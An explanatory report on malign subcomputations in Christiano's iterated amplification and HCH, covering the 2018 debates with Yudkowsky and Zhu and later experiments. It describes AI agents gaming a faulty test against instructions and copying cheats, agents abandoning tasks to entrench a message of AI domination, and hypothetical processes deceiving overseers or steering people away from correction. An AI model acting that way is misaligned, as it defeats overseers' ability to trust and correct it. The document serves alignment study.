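# Malign subcomputations in iterated amplification and HCH, 2016–2018

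## What are HCH and iterated amplification?

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for any person to do or judge. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who by 2018 worked at the AI company OpenAI, developed it between 2016 and 2018, mostly in blog posts. A person answers questions with help from several copies of an AI model, and a new model learns to imitate the whole group. The new model then becomes the helper, and the cycle repeats. The method approximates HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an imaginary arrangement in which a person can consult copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies, without end.

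The method is meant for tasks where people cannot supply a training signal, meaning labels, demonstrations or ratings that show a learning system how well it is doing. People can supply one for recognising images but, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, not for managing the security of a large computer network or setting economic policy. For such tasks, developers tend to fall back on a proxy that is easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. An agent that maximises reported satisfaction may maintain fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

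In iterated amplification, copies and models do most of the reasoning, and the person at the top sees only a small part of it. Christiano and his critics worried that some part of the process, called a malign subcomputation, might come to pursue aims opposed to those of the people it served.

### The tree of Hughs

Christiano defined HCH in a short post of 29 January 2016, *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he reposted in 2018. He imagined a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later a critic of the method, suggested the recursive acronym. Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", while granting that it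 had plenty of problems.

Suppose someone gives Hugh a day to decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. He may ask the machine ten questions, such as how useful each design would be, what each would cost, and what could go wrong. Each question goes to a separate copy of Hugh, who may ask ten questions of his own. The copy asked about cost asks what construction would cost, what maintenance would add over the years, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. The copy asked about construction looks up comparable projects and reports a figure without asking anything further, so his branch of the tree ends there. Each copy passes his answer back up the tree, and the Hugh at the top combines the ten answers he receives into a verdict.

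That tree has one Hugh at the top, ten below him and a hundred at the bottom, 111 in all. Together they think for 111 days, though no Hugh thinks for more than one. Each Hugh's clock has to stop while he waits for answers, which is one reason nobody could literally build the tree. A reader of the post, cousin_it, asked what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each person had a day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion Hughs, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", provided the Hughs could also pass each other references to stored material, but added that most people were less optimistic. One of them was cousin_it, who argued that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

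The tree is useful only if the questions get smaller as they are passed down. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody ever answers it. If the questions run in a circle, more than one pattern of answers can satisfy the definition. The same reader described a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving that same answer. Every Hugh returns it because every Hugh has received it, and the machine still meets its definition. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique in such cases, and said that anyone relying on it would have to work to rule out the bad solutions.

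In this basic form, a Hugh can only hand down a question and get back an answer. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, calls this weak HCH. By then Christiano usually meant strong HCH, in which the copies can also message one another and share an external memory. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research group that studied how people break down tasks, describes how a dialogue would work. When Hugh creates a copy, he gets a pointer to it, a short name such as @1. When he sends @1 a message, he gets a reply and a new pointer, @2, which stands for the copy as it is after that exchange. He can then ask @2 a follow-up question, return to @1 and start over as though the first exchange had never happened, or pass @2 to someone else, so that the copy studying risks can question the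 copy who estimated costs.

Pointers can also stand for data. Hugh could never include a list of a million entries in a question, but he can pass along a pointer to it, and each recipient opens only the part he needs. With this addition, the arrangement can carry out any computation, because each copy can perform one step of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Zhu compares the people in strong HCH to ants in a colony, who together implement a larger thinking system. A tree of Hughs could therefore run a program that no Hugh in it understands. Christiano took the idea furthest in meta-execution, a procedure in which no copy sees even the whole of its own question.

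### From the tree to a trained model

Because no one can hire a billion copies of one person, Christiano listed versions in the 2016 post that someone could build. One was a prediction algorithm that predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. Another was a reinforcement learner (a system that learns by maximising a reward) whose reward is the rating of a human who has consulted it. Neither can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. He guessed that the reinforcement learner would probably match its algorithm's full ability and that the predictor probably would not.

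Iterated amplification turns the idea into a training procedure. Call the person H and the current model A[n]. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the slow system in which H answers a question with the help of many calls to A[n]. Distil is the training step that produces a fast model which reproduces what the slow system does. The whole method is then one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Suppose the person can make ten calls per question, and A[0] is a useless model that answers at random. Amplify(H, A[0]) is then just the person working alone, so A[1] learns to answer like one person. Amplify(H, A[1]) is a person with ten imitation people to ask, so A[2] learns to answer like a group of eleven, and A[3] learns to answer like a tree of 111. To produce one training example for A[3], the trainers need only one person and ten calls to A[2]. They don't need the other 110 people, because each call returns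 roughly what a group of eleven would have said. Each round adds a level to the tree that the model imitates without adding to the work needed for each example.

Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that the model can replace even the one remaining human in some fraction of cases, for instance when it is confident, and consult a real human when it is unsure. Hubinger also notes that training by imitation reaches HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time, so any real run falls far short of the ideal.

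Iterated amplification resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero improves by searching ahead with its current neural network, which corresponds to amplification, and then training the network to match the result of the search, which corresponds to distillation. The rules of a game determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no such outside score. The only standard for a good answer comes from how the person splits up questions and combines the replies.

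The trained model copies the tree's answers but need not copy its steps. Christiano and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since solving a problem piece by piece can be far less efficient than solving it directly. But a trustworthy tree does not guarantee a trustworthy model, because the model's internal workings may differ from those of the people it imitates. For this reason, Christiano never meant Distil to be imitation alone. In Zhu's account, imitation gets the new model started, and most of the assurance comes from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified system rates the model's actions and, at random intervals, examines its reasons in depth. The amplified system can oversee the model because it is stronger than the model. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation.

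Christiano wrote up the scheme under several names. In 2016 he wrote about ALBA, an early version, and capability amplification, which he described that October as the problem of using a policy many times to implement a better one. Ajeya Cotra summarized the scheme in early 2018 under the title "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". On 16 March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote the objections later published as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He based his understanding of the approach on ALBA and Cotra's summary.

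### Why corrigibility

The argument for safety is inductive. If the first model behaves well, a person and several well-behaved helpers make a well-behaved group, and distillation turns a well-behaved group into a well-behaved model, then every model in the sequence behaves well, however capable it becomes. The choice of which property counts as good behavior matters a good deal, because that property must survive many repetitions of both steps.

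Christiano thought perfect knowledge of human values was a poor candidate, though it looks like a natural one. His first choice was for the system to be benign, meaning that it optimises in accordance with our preferences. In his June 2017 post *Corrigibility*, he wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along. As he uses the word, a corrigible agent helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. Others had often used the term for narrower behaviour, such as respecting an off-switch.

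Christiano argues that a corrigible agent helps to correct small errors in its picture of someone's values. An agent that simply maximises a slightly wrong version of those values will prefer to build successors that share its version, so the error persists or grows, and the person who tries to correct it becomes an adversary. A corrigible agent with the same error can predict that the person would like it fixed, so it accepts correction and builds successors that are closer to the mark. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", because a designer only has to land somewhere inside the basin for the system to move towards acceptable behaviour by itself. He also thought corrigibility was easy to learn, since an agent needs no subtle model of a person to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to.

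Yudkowsky doubted both claims. He suggested that something may seem easy to learn only because it is easy for humans, and that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weaker than people might reach extreme conclusions when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replied that any agent would find it far easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a good deception. On the second point, he expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons rather than be a rule for it to re-examine. That reply depends on how training would instill the trait, and in 2017 he had no experiment testing this. He gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and that would matter for analysing AI systems. He also conceded that learned corrigibility offers no protection when the learning itself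 fails on unfamiliar inputs.

Failures of that kind could push a system out of the basin. The literature of the period describes them using the term "consequentialist", meaning a process, such as a chess program, that chooses its actions by predicting their results and comparing them with a goal. This usage is unrelated to the ethical theory. Hubinger applies the distinction to the models that amplification produces. A model may pick the answer closest to what HCH would say, or it may pick answers for their effects. In his fairly mild example of the second case, a model makes its answers simpler and less useful because a person who receives simple answers is easier to predict.

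A benign failure comes from incompetence, as when one of the hundred Hughs at the bottom of the tree forgets about inflation and returns the wrong maintenance bill. In a malign failure, some process in the tree is trying to get the second transit design built, and it gives the Hugh above a false figure chosen to be believable. Greater skill makes honest mistakes rarer but deliberate deception harder to catch. People in these debates called a malign subcomputation an optimization daemon when a selection process such as training or search had produced it. The first entry in Zhu's list of the open problems that Christiano considered most important includes making oversight reliable enough to stop daemons from arising during distillation.

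### The first experiment

Christiano and colleagues published the first experimental results on iterated amplification in October 2018. They trained a model X, a Transformer (the neural network design behind modern language models), to answer questions about a set of facts, such as the edges of a graph. An expert H answered sampled questions by asking X subquestions and combining its answers. A second model, H', learned from records of these sessions to predict the expert's subquestions and final answers. H' then took the expert's place and worked with X to answer many more questions, and X trained on those answers. All of these steps ran in parallel, so the answers X trained on improved as X did.

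The expert was a hand-coded program that could split a question in each of five tasks. X had to learn to answer the question without splitting it.

| Task | Question | How the expert splits it | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after a shuffle repeats k times? | Go half the way, then half again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on earlier ones? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
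| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to this vertex's part of the graph? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one vertex to another? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

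X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on the correct answers. The method took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning, but it needed only thousands of calls to the expert, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. The training curves for permutation powering also show how errors pass up a tree. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at a given depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because each deeper answer depends on several shallower ones all being right.

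This is good evidence that the training loop can be stable without any outside score, which is what the researchers set out to show, but it has almost no bearing on malign processes. X's replies could not persuade the scripted expert the way an argument might persuade a person, because the script applied a fixed rule to them and returned a question mark when they were inconsistent. The model handled sentences of two to eight symbols, from a vocabulary of ten to thirty, which leaves no room for persuasion. When the expert needed a basic fact, such as whether an edge existed, a lookup gave it the correct answer, so it did not have to trust X.

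The measurements would not have detected a daemon. The researchers scored accuracy on held-out problems of the same kinds as the training problems, and they had chosen the training questions so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to appear among them. A model with hostile aims that waited for an unusual input would have earned the same score as an honest one, though nothing about these tasks gives a reason to expect such a model. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the tasks as having direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know" and says that the team had not yet put an actual human in the loop but planned to.

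## How could a tree of well-meaning people contain a hostile process?

Christiano argued that a system turns against its users only when some optimization pressure, a process that keeps favouring certain results over others, pushes it that way. He did not argue that a tree is safe because everyone in it means well, an inference Yudkowsky had attacked. He hoped to find the harmful pressures and keep them out of the tree. In the comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one reader accused him of claiming to have removed them already, and objected that even ordinary people who work for others often pursue their own interests.

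Christiano replied that the goal was to remove the pressures, and named three "malign optimization pressures" he was still struggling with. First, people in the tree may run powerful searches on purpose, because a tree that never did so would fall behind other AI systems. Second, ideas that pass from person to person undergo a kind of natural selection. Third, one of the people may start to pursue hostile ends, at random or in particular situations. His work on security amplification describes another route, in which a group sets up harmful optimization by accident while every member behaves sensibly. He did not think he had found every route, and said that doing so would require a clearer picture of optimization and corrigibility.

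### One person fails

The simplest way is for one Hugh to become hostile. Christiano supposed that he himself might feel an irresistible urge to destroy on one day in a million. For one person, that is one day every 2,700 years. In a tree with ten levels, about 1,100 of the 1.1 billion Hughs would feel that urge. Even the small tree of 111 Hughs has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of containing such a Hugh.

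Nine-tenths of the Hughs in such a tree sit on the bottom level, where a hostile one can do little more than report a false fact, such as the wrong price for steel rail. A hostile Hugh just below the top controls a tenth of the tree and can ask his 111 million helpers which arguments the Hugh above him is likely to find convincing. They will work out a good answer, because nothing about the question looks hostile. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried about a milder version of this, in which assistants have so much power over those below them that any with "even a little desire for personal happiness" might be tempted to trade favours.

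Christiano proposed reliability amplification to deal with random failures. It combines the answers of several copies so that a rare bad answer does not decide the outcome. This works only if the copies fail independently.

Some failures are correlated across copies. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of a "weirdly compelling argument" that causes a group of well-behaved agents to "go insane". Suppose a Hugh who is looking up comparable transit projects finds a consultant's report arguing that the city council is corrupt and that an honest adviser would deceive it. If the argument convinces one Hugh, it convinces any Hugh who reads it, so a vote among ten copies who had read it would be unanimous. Christiano called such an input an attack and proposed security amplification, which tries to make a group harder to attack than any of its members, mainly by dividing the material so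 that nobody reads the whole argument.

Observers can estimate how often a Hugh fails at random by watching enough Hughs for enough days. This may not reveal attacks, because an attack may never turn up in ordinary work and then appear as soon as something in the tree starts to look for it or spread it.

### Ideas that spread

A Hugh who has been converted by an argument does more harm if he passes it on. Copies of Hugh also pass on warnings, turns of phrase and ways of working in their questions and answers, and they repeat some more than others. In strong HCH, messages and shared memory let these spread in any direction.

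Suppose somebody adds a line to a question about the second transit design: "Cost estimates for this design always come out too low, so please warn anyone you consult." The Hughs who read it mean well, and some pass it on because a careful person would pass on a warning. In branches where nobody checks the claim, whether it is true has little effect on how far it spreads. A more alarming version would probably spread further, and so might one that gave the reader a reason not to discuss it with the Hugh above him.

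Small differences in how often people copy a warning can add up quickly. This can be illustrated with a simple model, invented for this report and not taken from Christiano or his critics. In this model, each Hugh asks ten subquestions, and a Hugh who has read the warning copies it into each one with probability p. He therefore creates 10p new readers on average, which is half a reader if p is 0.05 and two if p is 0.2.

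| Levels below the first reader | Hughs on that level | Expected readers if p = 0.05 | Expected readers if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.063 | 16 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.031 | 32 |

The dividing line is p = 0.1, where each reader produces one more on average. The warning with p = 0.05 has about a 98% chance of dying out by the fifth level, and the one with p = 0.2 has about a 16% chance. The second is four times as likely to be copied and has, on average, about a thousand times as many readers by the fifth level, so it is selected without anyone in the tree choosing it.

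The more successful warning is still rare, reaching only 32 of the 100,000 Hughs on the fifth level, or about one in 3,000. But in this model a Hugh can only get the warning from the Hugh above him, so every reader below the first reports to another reader. Each reader gets ten answers back, and on average two come from people who have read the same warning, which looks to him like independent confirmation.

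The model only covers copying. Christiano also worried that patterns under selection might become powerful consequentialists, with aims that nobody in the tree had chosen. For this to happen, the patterns would have to vary, and those that, in effect, reason about their readers and steer them would have to spread best. Ten levels allow only nine rounds of copying on the way down, which is very few for evolution. A shared memory removes that limit, because a pattern can stay there while one Hugh after another reads it.

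Christiano thought that reliability and security amplification could probably deal with this too, since they apply to groups as well as individuals, but he had no way to show it. He wrote that the biggest thing missing was tools for analysing the problem, which he found complicated and confusing, and he suspected that better tools might reveal further problems.

Researchers can now watch ideas spread among AI agents, which are programs built on language models that use tools and act with little human direction. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. In one setting, pairs of agents briefly exchanged messages, then remembered only what they had written to their own files. An idea counted as transmitted if the second agent's files contained it, along with something likely to make the agent spread it further.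 The paper gives the same threshold as the copying model. If each meeting transmits the idea with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/p others.

The ideas changed as agents passed them on. After several meetings, a message about American dominance became a remark about how much the agents depended on their computer's operating system. In at least one chain, the message kept spreading just as well after its original ideology had faded. This matters for Christiano's worry because selection for spreading does not by itself preserve an aim. To get messages that kept their content over many meetings, Papadopoulos and colleagues had to select for fidelity as well as spread. They had a language model rewrite the messages over several generations and kept the versions that did well on both. Some of these versions included orders to copy the text word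 for word.

In a second setting, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a message to spread. A message calling for AI systems to dominate humans led agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash to abandon their tasks and write scripts to keep the message in place. Such messages rarely led to truly harmful actions, and agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not take up the idea. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

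*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments did not select for behaviour that spreads. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever it recognised that test. Most of the experiments used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of these agents cheated when working alone.

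The agents then worked in teams with a shared file, which listed the code each teammate had last submitted and labelled it accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The label made a difference, but agents also copied cheats that were not labelled accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Similarly, a Hugh who passes on an argument marked "false" may still influence the Hugh who receives it.

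To see whether a habit could spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying did not account for all the cheating, since some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when they started with an empty record. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds.

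Other results suggest that the habit often did not carry over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, 70% against 32%. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller, 39% against 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. The fresh agent is the closest match to a Hugh in the basic tree, who starts his day knowing only the question he has been given. The shared file is closer to strong HCH.

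Vaid's experiments show a habit spreading, but they don't show a goal-directed process arising. The cheat spread partly because it passed the faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Nothing in the results suggests that any version of the cheat got better at persuading agents, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first one. The experiments were also limited to programming problems with a single faulty test.

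The differences between models are harder to apply to a tree. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. In a mixed population, resistant agents can slow the spread of an idea. A tree of Hughs has no such mixture, so either every Hugh can resist a given idea or none can.

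### Searching for an answer

The people in the tree may also run a dangerous search without knowing it. Human problem-solving sometimes depends on a flash of insight, which nobody can divide into subquestions. Christiano suggested that a tree could replace insight with brute force, by generating a very large number of candidate solutions and having copies evaluate each one. He also recognized that such a search is a powerful optimization and may turn up an attack on the process that evaluates the solutions.

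Suppose the Hughs want a cheap way to carry the second transit line across a river. They generate written proposals more or less at random, and one in a million happens to contain a passage that makes any Hugh who reads it give the proposal full marks. (The figure is made up.) A Hugh who considers ten proposals has one chance in 100,000 of meeting such a passage. A search through a million proposals has a 63% chance of including one, and a search through ten million will almost certainly include one. The search will then select that proposal over every honest one because it has the highest score, and the Hughs will be misled even though nobody wrote the passage to deceive them.

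Yudkowsky described a harsher case, in which a very large group ends up running a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly breeds better candidates, to maximise its own members' approval. He expected the search to hack the members, "who are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can optimise in this way, and proposed putting more effort into evaluation than into search. Candidates are easy to generate, so the tree can spend far more work judging each one, and can divide that work so that no copy reads a whole proposal. Security amplification would therefore have to protect the evaluator too, which it can do only if the work of evaluating a solution can also be divided into small pieces.

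Another commenter on the post doubted that brute force was worth using, because it is slow and because cleverer searches can steer away from dangerous candidates before anyone has to look at them. Christiano was not worried about speed, because only the distilled model has to be fast. But on the safety concern, he agreed that brute force merely turns the problem of finding a good solution into the problem of securely judging one.

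A related danger comes from theories that nobody understands. To forecast how many people will ride each line, the Hughs might try millions of formulas and keep the one that best fits thirty years of records, without knowing why it works. Christiano accepted that such a formula might be an optimization daemon. For instance, it could contain a process that forecasts accurately so that it stays in use, then skews the one forecast that decides between the two designs.

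He thought people could defend against this, because somewhere in its calculations a daemon must work out how to subvert the system. If the Hughs can divide up the job of understanding those calculations, they can find the plot before they rely on the forecast. One worry is that the inspection would need searches of its own, each of which might produce another daemon. Christiano replied that the inspectors only have to repeat the kinds of search that the daemon performs to make sense of the world. These are easier than the search that found the daemon, so the chain of inspections ends.

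The reply depends on daemons being easier to take apart than other opaque theories. Christiano granted that there are probably theories that people cannot break into parts, and the Hughs turn to blind fitting precisely when they have no theory they understand. If they cannot tell a harmless opaque formula from a daemon, they have to throw out both, and the tree loses some of the ability the search was meant to provide.

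### Optimizing by accident

The last route can occur without a bad day, an attack or a search through strange candidates. Suppose the Hugh at the top asks one copy, "What does the user want?" The copy returns a fair summary of the city's values, with weights for journey times, cost and equal treatment of the districts. The first Hugh then asks another copy, "What behaviour is best by those values?" The second copy works honestly from the summary and concludes that the best course is to give the council a single finished plan and as little reason as possible to reopen the question, because delay costs money and the summary leaves out the council's right to change its mind.

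Christiano used this pair of questions to show how a group can stop being corrigible through innocuous steps alone. A helpful group that answers them ends up maximising a fixed picture of someone's values, which is the kind of agent he had adopted corrigibility to avoid.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives a more ordinary example, in which a person wants to increase YouTube's revenue and one group of agents suggests increasing the number of views. Another group pursues that subgoal competently, without knowing what it is for, and triple-counts all the views. A manager who compared views with revenue would soon notice the mistake. The advice about the council is more dangerous because it makes people less likely to look for a problem.

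The FAQ also accepts that instructions get distorted as they pass through layers of helpers, so a helper a hundred layers down may badly misunderstand what the person at the top cares about. It says each helper should therefore be extremely cautious about whether it has understood its task, and should check with whoever assigned it when unsure. In the transit case, the second copy would ask whether the council wanted to keep its options open. But it would ask only if it noticed something to be unsure about, and a tidy list of weights gives it little reason for doubt.

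The remedies for the other routes do not help much here. Voting among copies cannot catch the error, because no copy has malfunctioned and three copies with the same summary would probably reach the same conclusion. Dividing the work into smaller pieces may make things worse, because a copy who sees only the weights, and never the people they describe, is less likely to remember that those people might change their minds.

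Christiano recognised that this route requires the person in the tree not only to be sensible but also to understand which kinds of optimization cause trouble and avoid setting them up. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably do this already, but realistically he expected it to go well only because he expected progress on the theory. According to the FAQ, one of the agenda's most important open problems is whether people can divide up every task they care about without in effect building a general AI "out of human transistors".

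## Do the good intentions of the parts carry over to the whole?

Yudkowsky's first objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* was that if a tree of Hughs amounts to a general AI built out of people, the good intentions of those people may have no effect on what it does. He argued that a group of aligned agents, meaning agents that try to do what the people they serve want, is not guaranteed to be aligned as a whole, though he did not claim that such a group always turns hostile. In his view, Christiano therefore needed a further assumption and had to state it.

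### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's illustration reverses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The rules let him pass out sensible answers to questions in Chinese, although he has no idea what the symbols mean. Searle argued that because the man does not understand Chinese, neither does the room. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese, and that it would be a similar mistake to infer that the room is kind because the man is kind. If the room orders dinner from a Chinese menu, the man's taste in food does not influence the order.

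Yudkowsky had earlier asked Christiano what a big group of small agents would look like before distillation compressed it into one model. As Yudkowsky tells it, Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around other people's phone numbers, and nobody has an overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

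In Yudkowsky's view, an agent's alignment applies only to things the agent understands. A Hugh who can see that a transit plan would cut off a poor district will object to it, but if the plan exists only as a pattern across the work of a million Hughs, none of them can object, however much they care about the district. Letting the Hughs use their own judgment on individual steps does not fix this, because a Hugh who changes a step still cannot tell whether the larger calculation is doing good or harm.

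Yudkowsky used the example of inventing Hessian-free optimization, a way of training a neural network that uses information about how the slope of its error changes without writing out the Hessian, the full table of those changes. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table has a trillion entries. The agents in his example start the day knowing only concrete arithmetic, can get as far as understanding algebra by evening, and then stop running. He asked how a group of them could invent the method without in effect operating a Turing machine that runs a general AI.

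Yudkowsky picked Hessian-free optimization because it has no obvious everyday counterpart. People can grasp a second derivative through a metaphor such as acceleration. He knew of no metaphor that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone without calculus to use it in an engineering design, and he thought such a person was very unlikely to come up with one. He compared the agents to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

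He also doubted that such a group would keep getting wiser. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. A second network learns to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, the first continues from there, and the cycle repeats. If the original network stops improving, so does everything built from it, and no outside score reveals the problem. Amplification likewise can make people only as wise as they would become by thinking for longer.

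Christiano accepted this limit. He thought that humans, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. Yudkowsky was fairly willing to trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But he understood that the method would use agents who might be less able than an average human and who would work for only a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. He was not sure that a group of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel.

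### Christiano's assumption and how to test it

Christiano also assumed that only optimization pressure makes a system hostile. He proposed starting with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combining them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeating the process. If each step succeeds, no agent needs an overview of the whole tree, because nothing in it is pushing towards a bad result.

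Hugh's good intentions play a fairly small part in this. One commenter on the post took them to guarantee only that no Hugh is trying to sabotage the group by finding the worst possible answer. The rest of the safety comes from people thinking carefully in advance about how each Hugh should act. A list of prescribed actions might then work as well as a kind person.

Another commenter pointed out that ordinary companies are made of people, achieve things no one person could, and are only moderately misaligned. He credited this to executives, who know roughly what the whole company is doing even though they rely on managers for the details. His point supports Yudkowsky at least as much as Christiano, since the bureaucracy Christiano had described has no executives with an overview.

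Since well-meaning agents can still carry out a harmful optimization, Christiano thought the disagreement depended on whether people can divide up intellectual work without such optimization. He wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and test them. He ruled out Hessian-free optimization as a task because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he expected to manage tasks that seemed even harder to him.

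Christiano wrote in the comments that he saw a good chance that people with moderate training and experience could learn to break a task like this into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. If so, he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. For hard tasks he had in mind partial demonstrations, in which ordinary people would stand in for some branches of the tree and write out the detailed reasoning only for branches that a sceptic challenged. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, had a weak intuition that many important tasks do not divide easily, but he too was optimistic that experiments could settle the question.

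Two years later, a commenter asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano said they had not. He was happy with the progress overall, though it was much slower than he had hoped, even on physics problems he considered well short of inventing Hessian-free optimization. He invited the commenter to check again in a year and to count it as further evidence if things did not look much better. The missed date does not show that such work is indivisible, and Christiano said most of what he had learned concerned people, institutions and getting things done. But his 2018 case for amplification relied heavily on a claim that experiments had still not supported, though he had expected them to do so soon.

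### Human transistors

Alex Zhu made the most precise version of Yudkowsky's objection in the comments. He took as his example the problem of how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. His argument has five steps:

1. However people divide up this problem, solving it takes the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist.
2. That reasoning involves accumulating new knowledge and combining it to draw new conclusions.
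3. In the tree, this would end up happening on a "virtual machine" AI, in which people play the part of transistors.
4. Unless people know how to make sure that a piece of reasoning is safe, for instance free of daemons, they do not know how to make a safe virtual machine.
5. So either the people in the tree recognise the danger and cannot solve the problem, or they go ahead unsafely and risk a catastrophe.

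Christiano asked whether Zhu believed that 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, could not match one scientist who thinks for a year. Christiano could imagine this for problems that need unusual creativity, but not for uploading a brain, where different people can consider different approaches, models and constraints. Zhu replied that he would be surprised if the 100,000 scientists could not match the one, and that his doubts were about people who each work for a much shorter time.

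| Arrangement | Total thinking time | Zhu's view |
|---|---|---|
| One scientist for a year | 1 year | The standard to match |
| 100,000 scientists for a week each | About 1,900 years | Would probably match it, plausibly in safety |
| A trillion scientists for ten minutes each | About 19 million years | Sceptical |

Zhu also thought that ten million ten-minute scientists could not match a single one-week scientist unless they acted as transistors, even though together they would have about 10,000 times as long to think. He had not considered the ten-minute threshold carefully and said he might revise it. He was even more doubtful about two-minute scientists.

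He explained this by the time it takes to catch up. He compared the scientists to alchemists who had to spend part of their lives learning what earlier alchemists had discovered before they could make progress. Suppose it takes a day or two to absorb everything the tree has produced so far. A scientist with a week has most of it left for new work and can keep the whole state of the problem in his head while he does it, but a scientist with ten minutes runs out of time before he finishes reading. With ten-minute scientists, the tree can make further progress only if the knowledge stays spread over many people, none of whom understands what it means as a whole.

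Another commenter thought that even a week might be too short for the most important scientific and engineering problems. He could imagine a scientist needing the whole week to digest his predecessors' work, and his successor then having to do the same. If that is right, Zhu's safe region is smaller than Zhu thought, and much depends on how far people can compress their progress before passing it on.

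Christiano replied that the group has to divide up the knowledge as well as the work. One person can be responsible for one constraint on a theory and another for a second constraint, while a third handles only "the theory that satisfies both". In the transit case, one Hugh might know how riders respond to fares and another how they respond to journey times. A third would work with the forecast that fits both accounts without learning either. Christiano asked Zhu what a scientist can do with knowledge in his head that a group could not do in this way.

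Christiano also answered the claim that calculus, Yudkowsky's example, must be held in a single mind. He argued that anything people can write down formally is easy to distribute. A mathematician's intuition quickly reaches conclusions that would take a long time by formal steps, but amplification doesn't need to be fast. Knowledge that exists only as trained skill in one person's brain is harder to distribute, and he conceded that the tree might have to relearn some skills from scratch.

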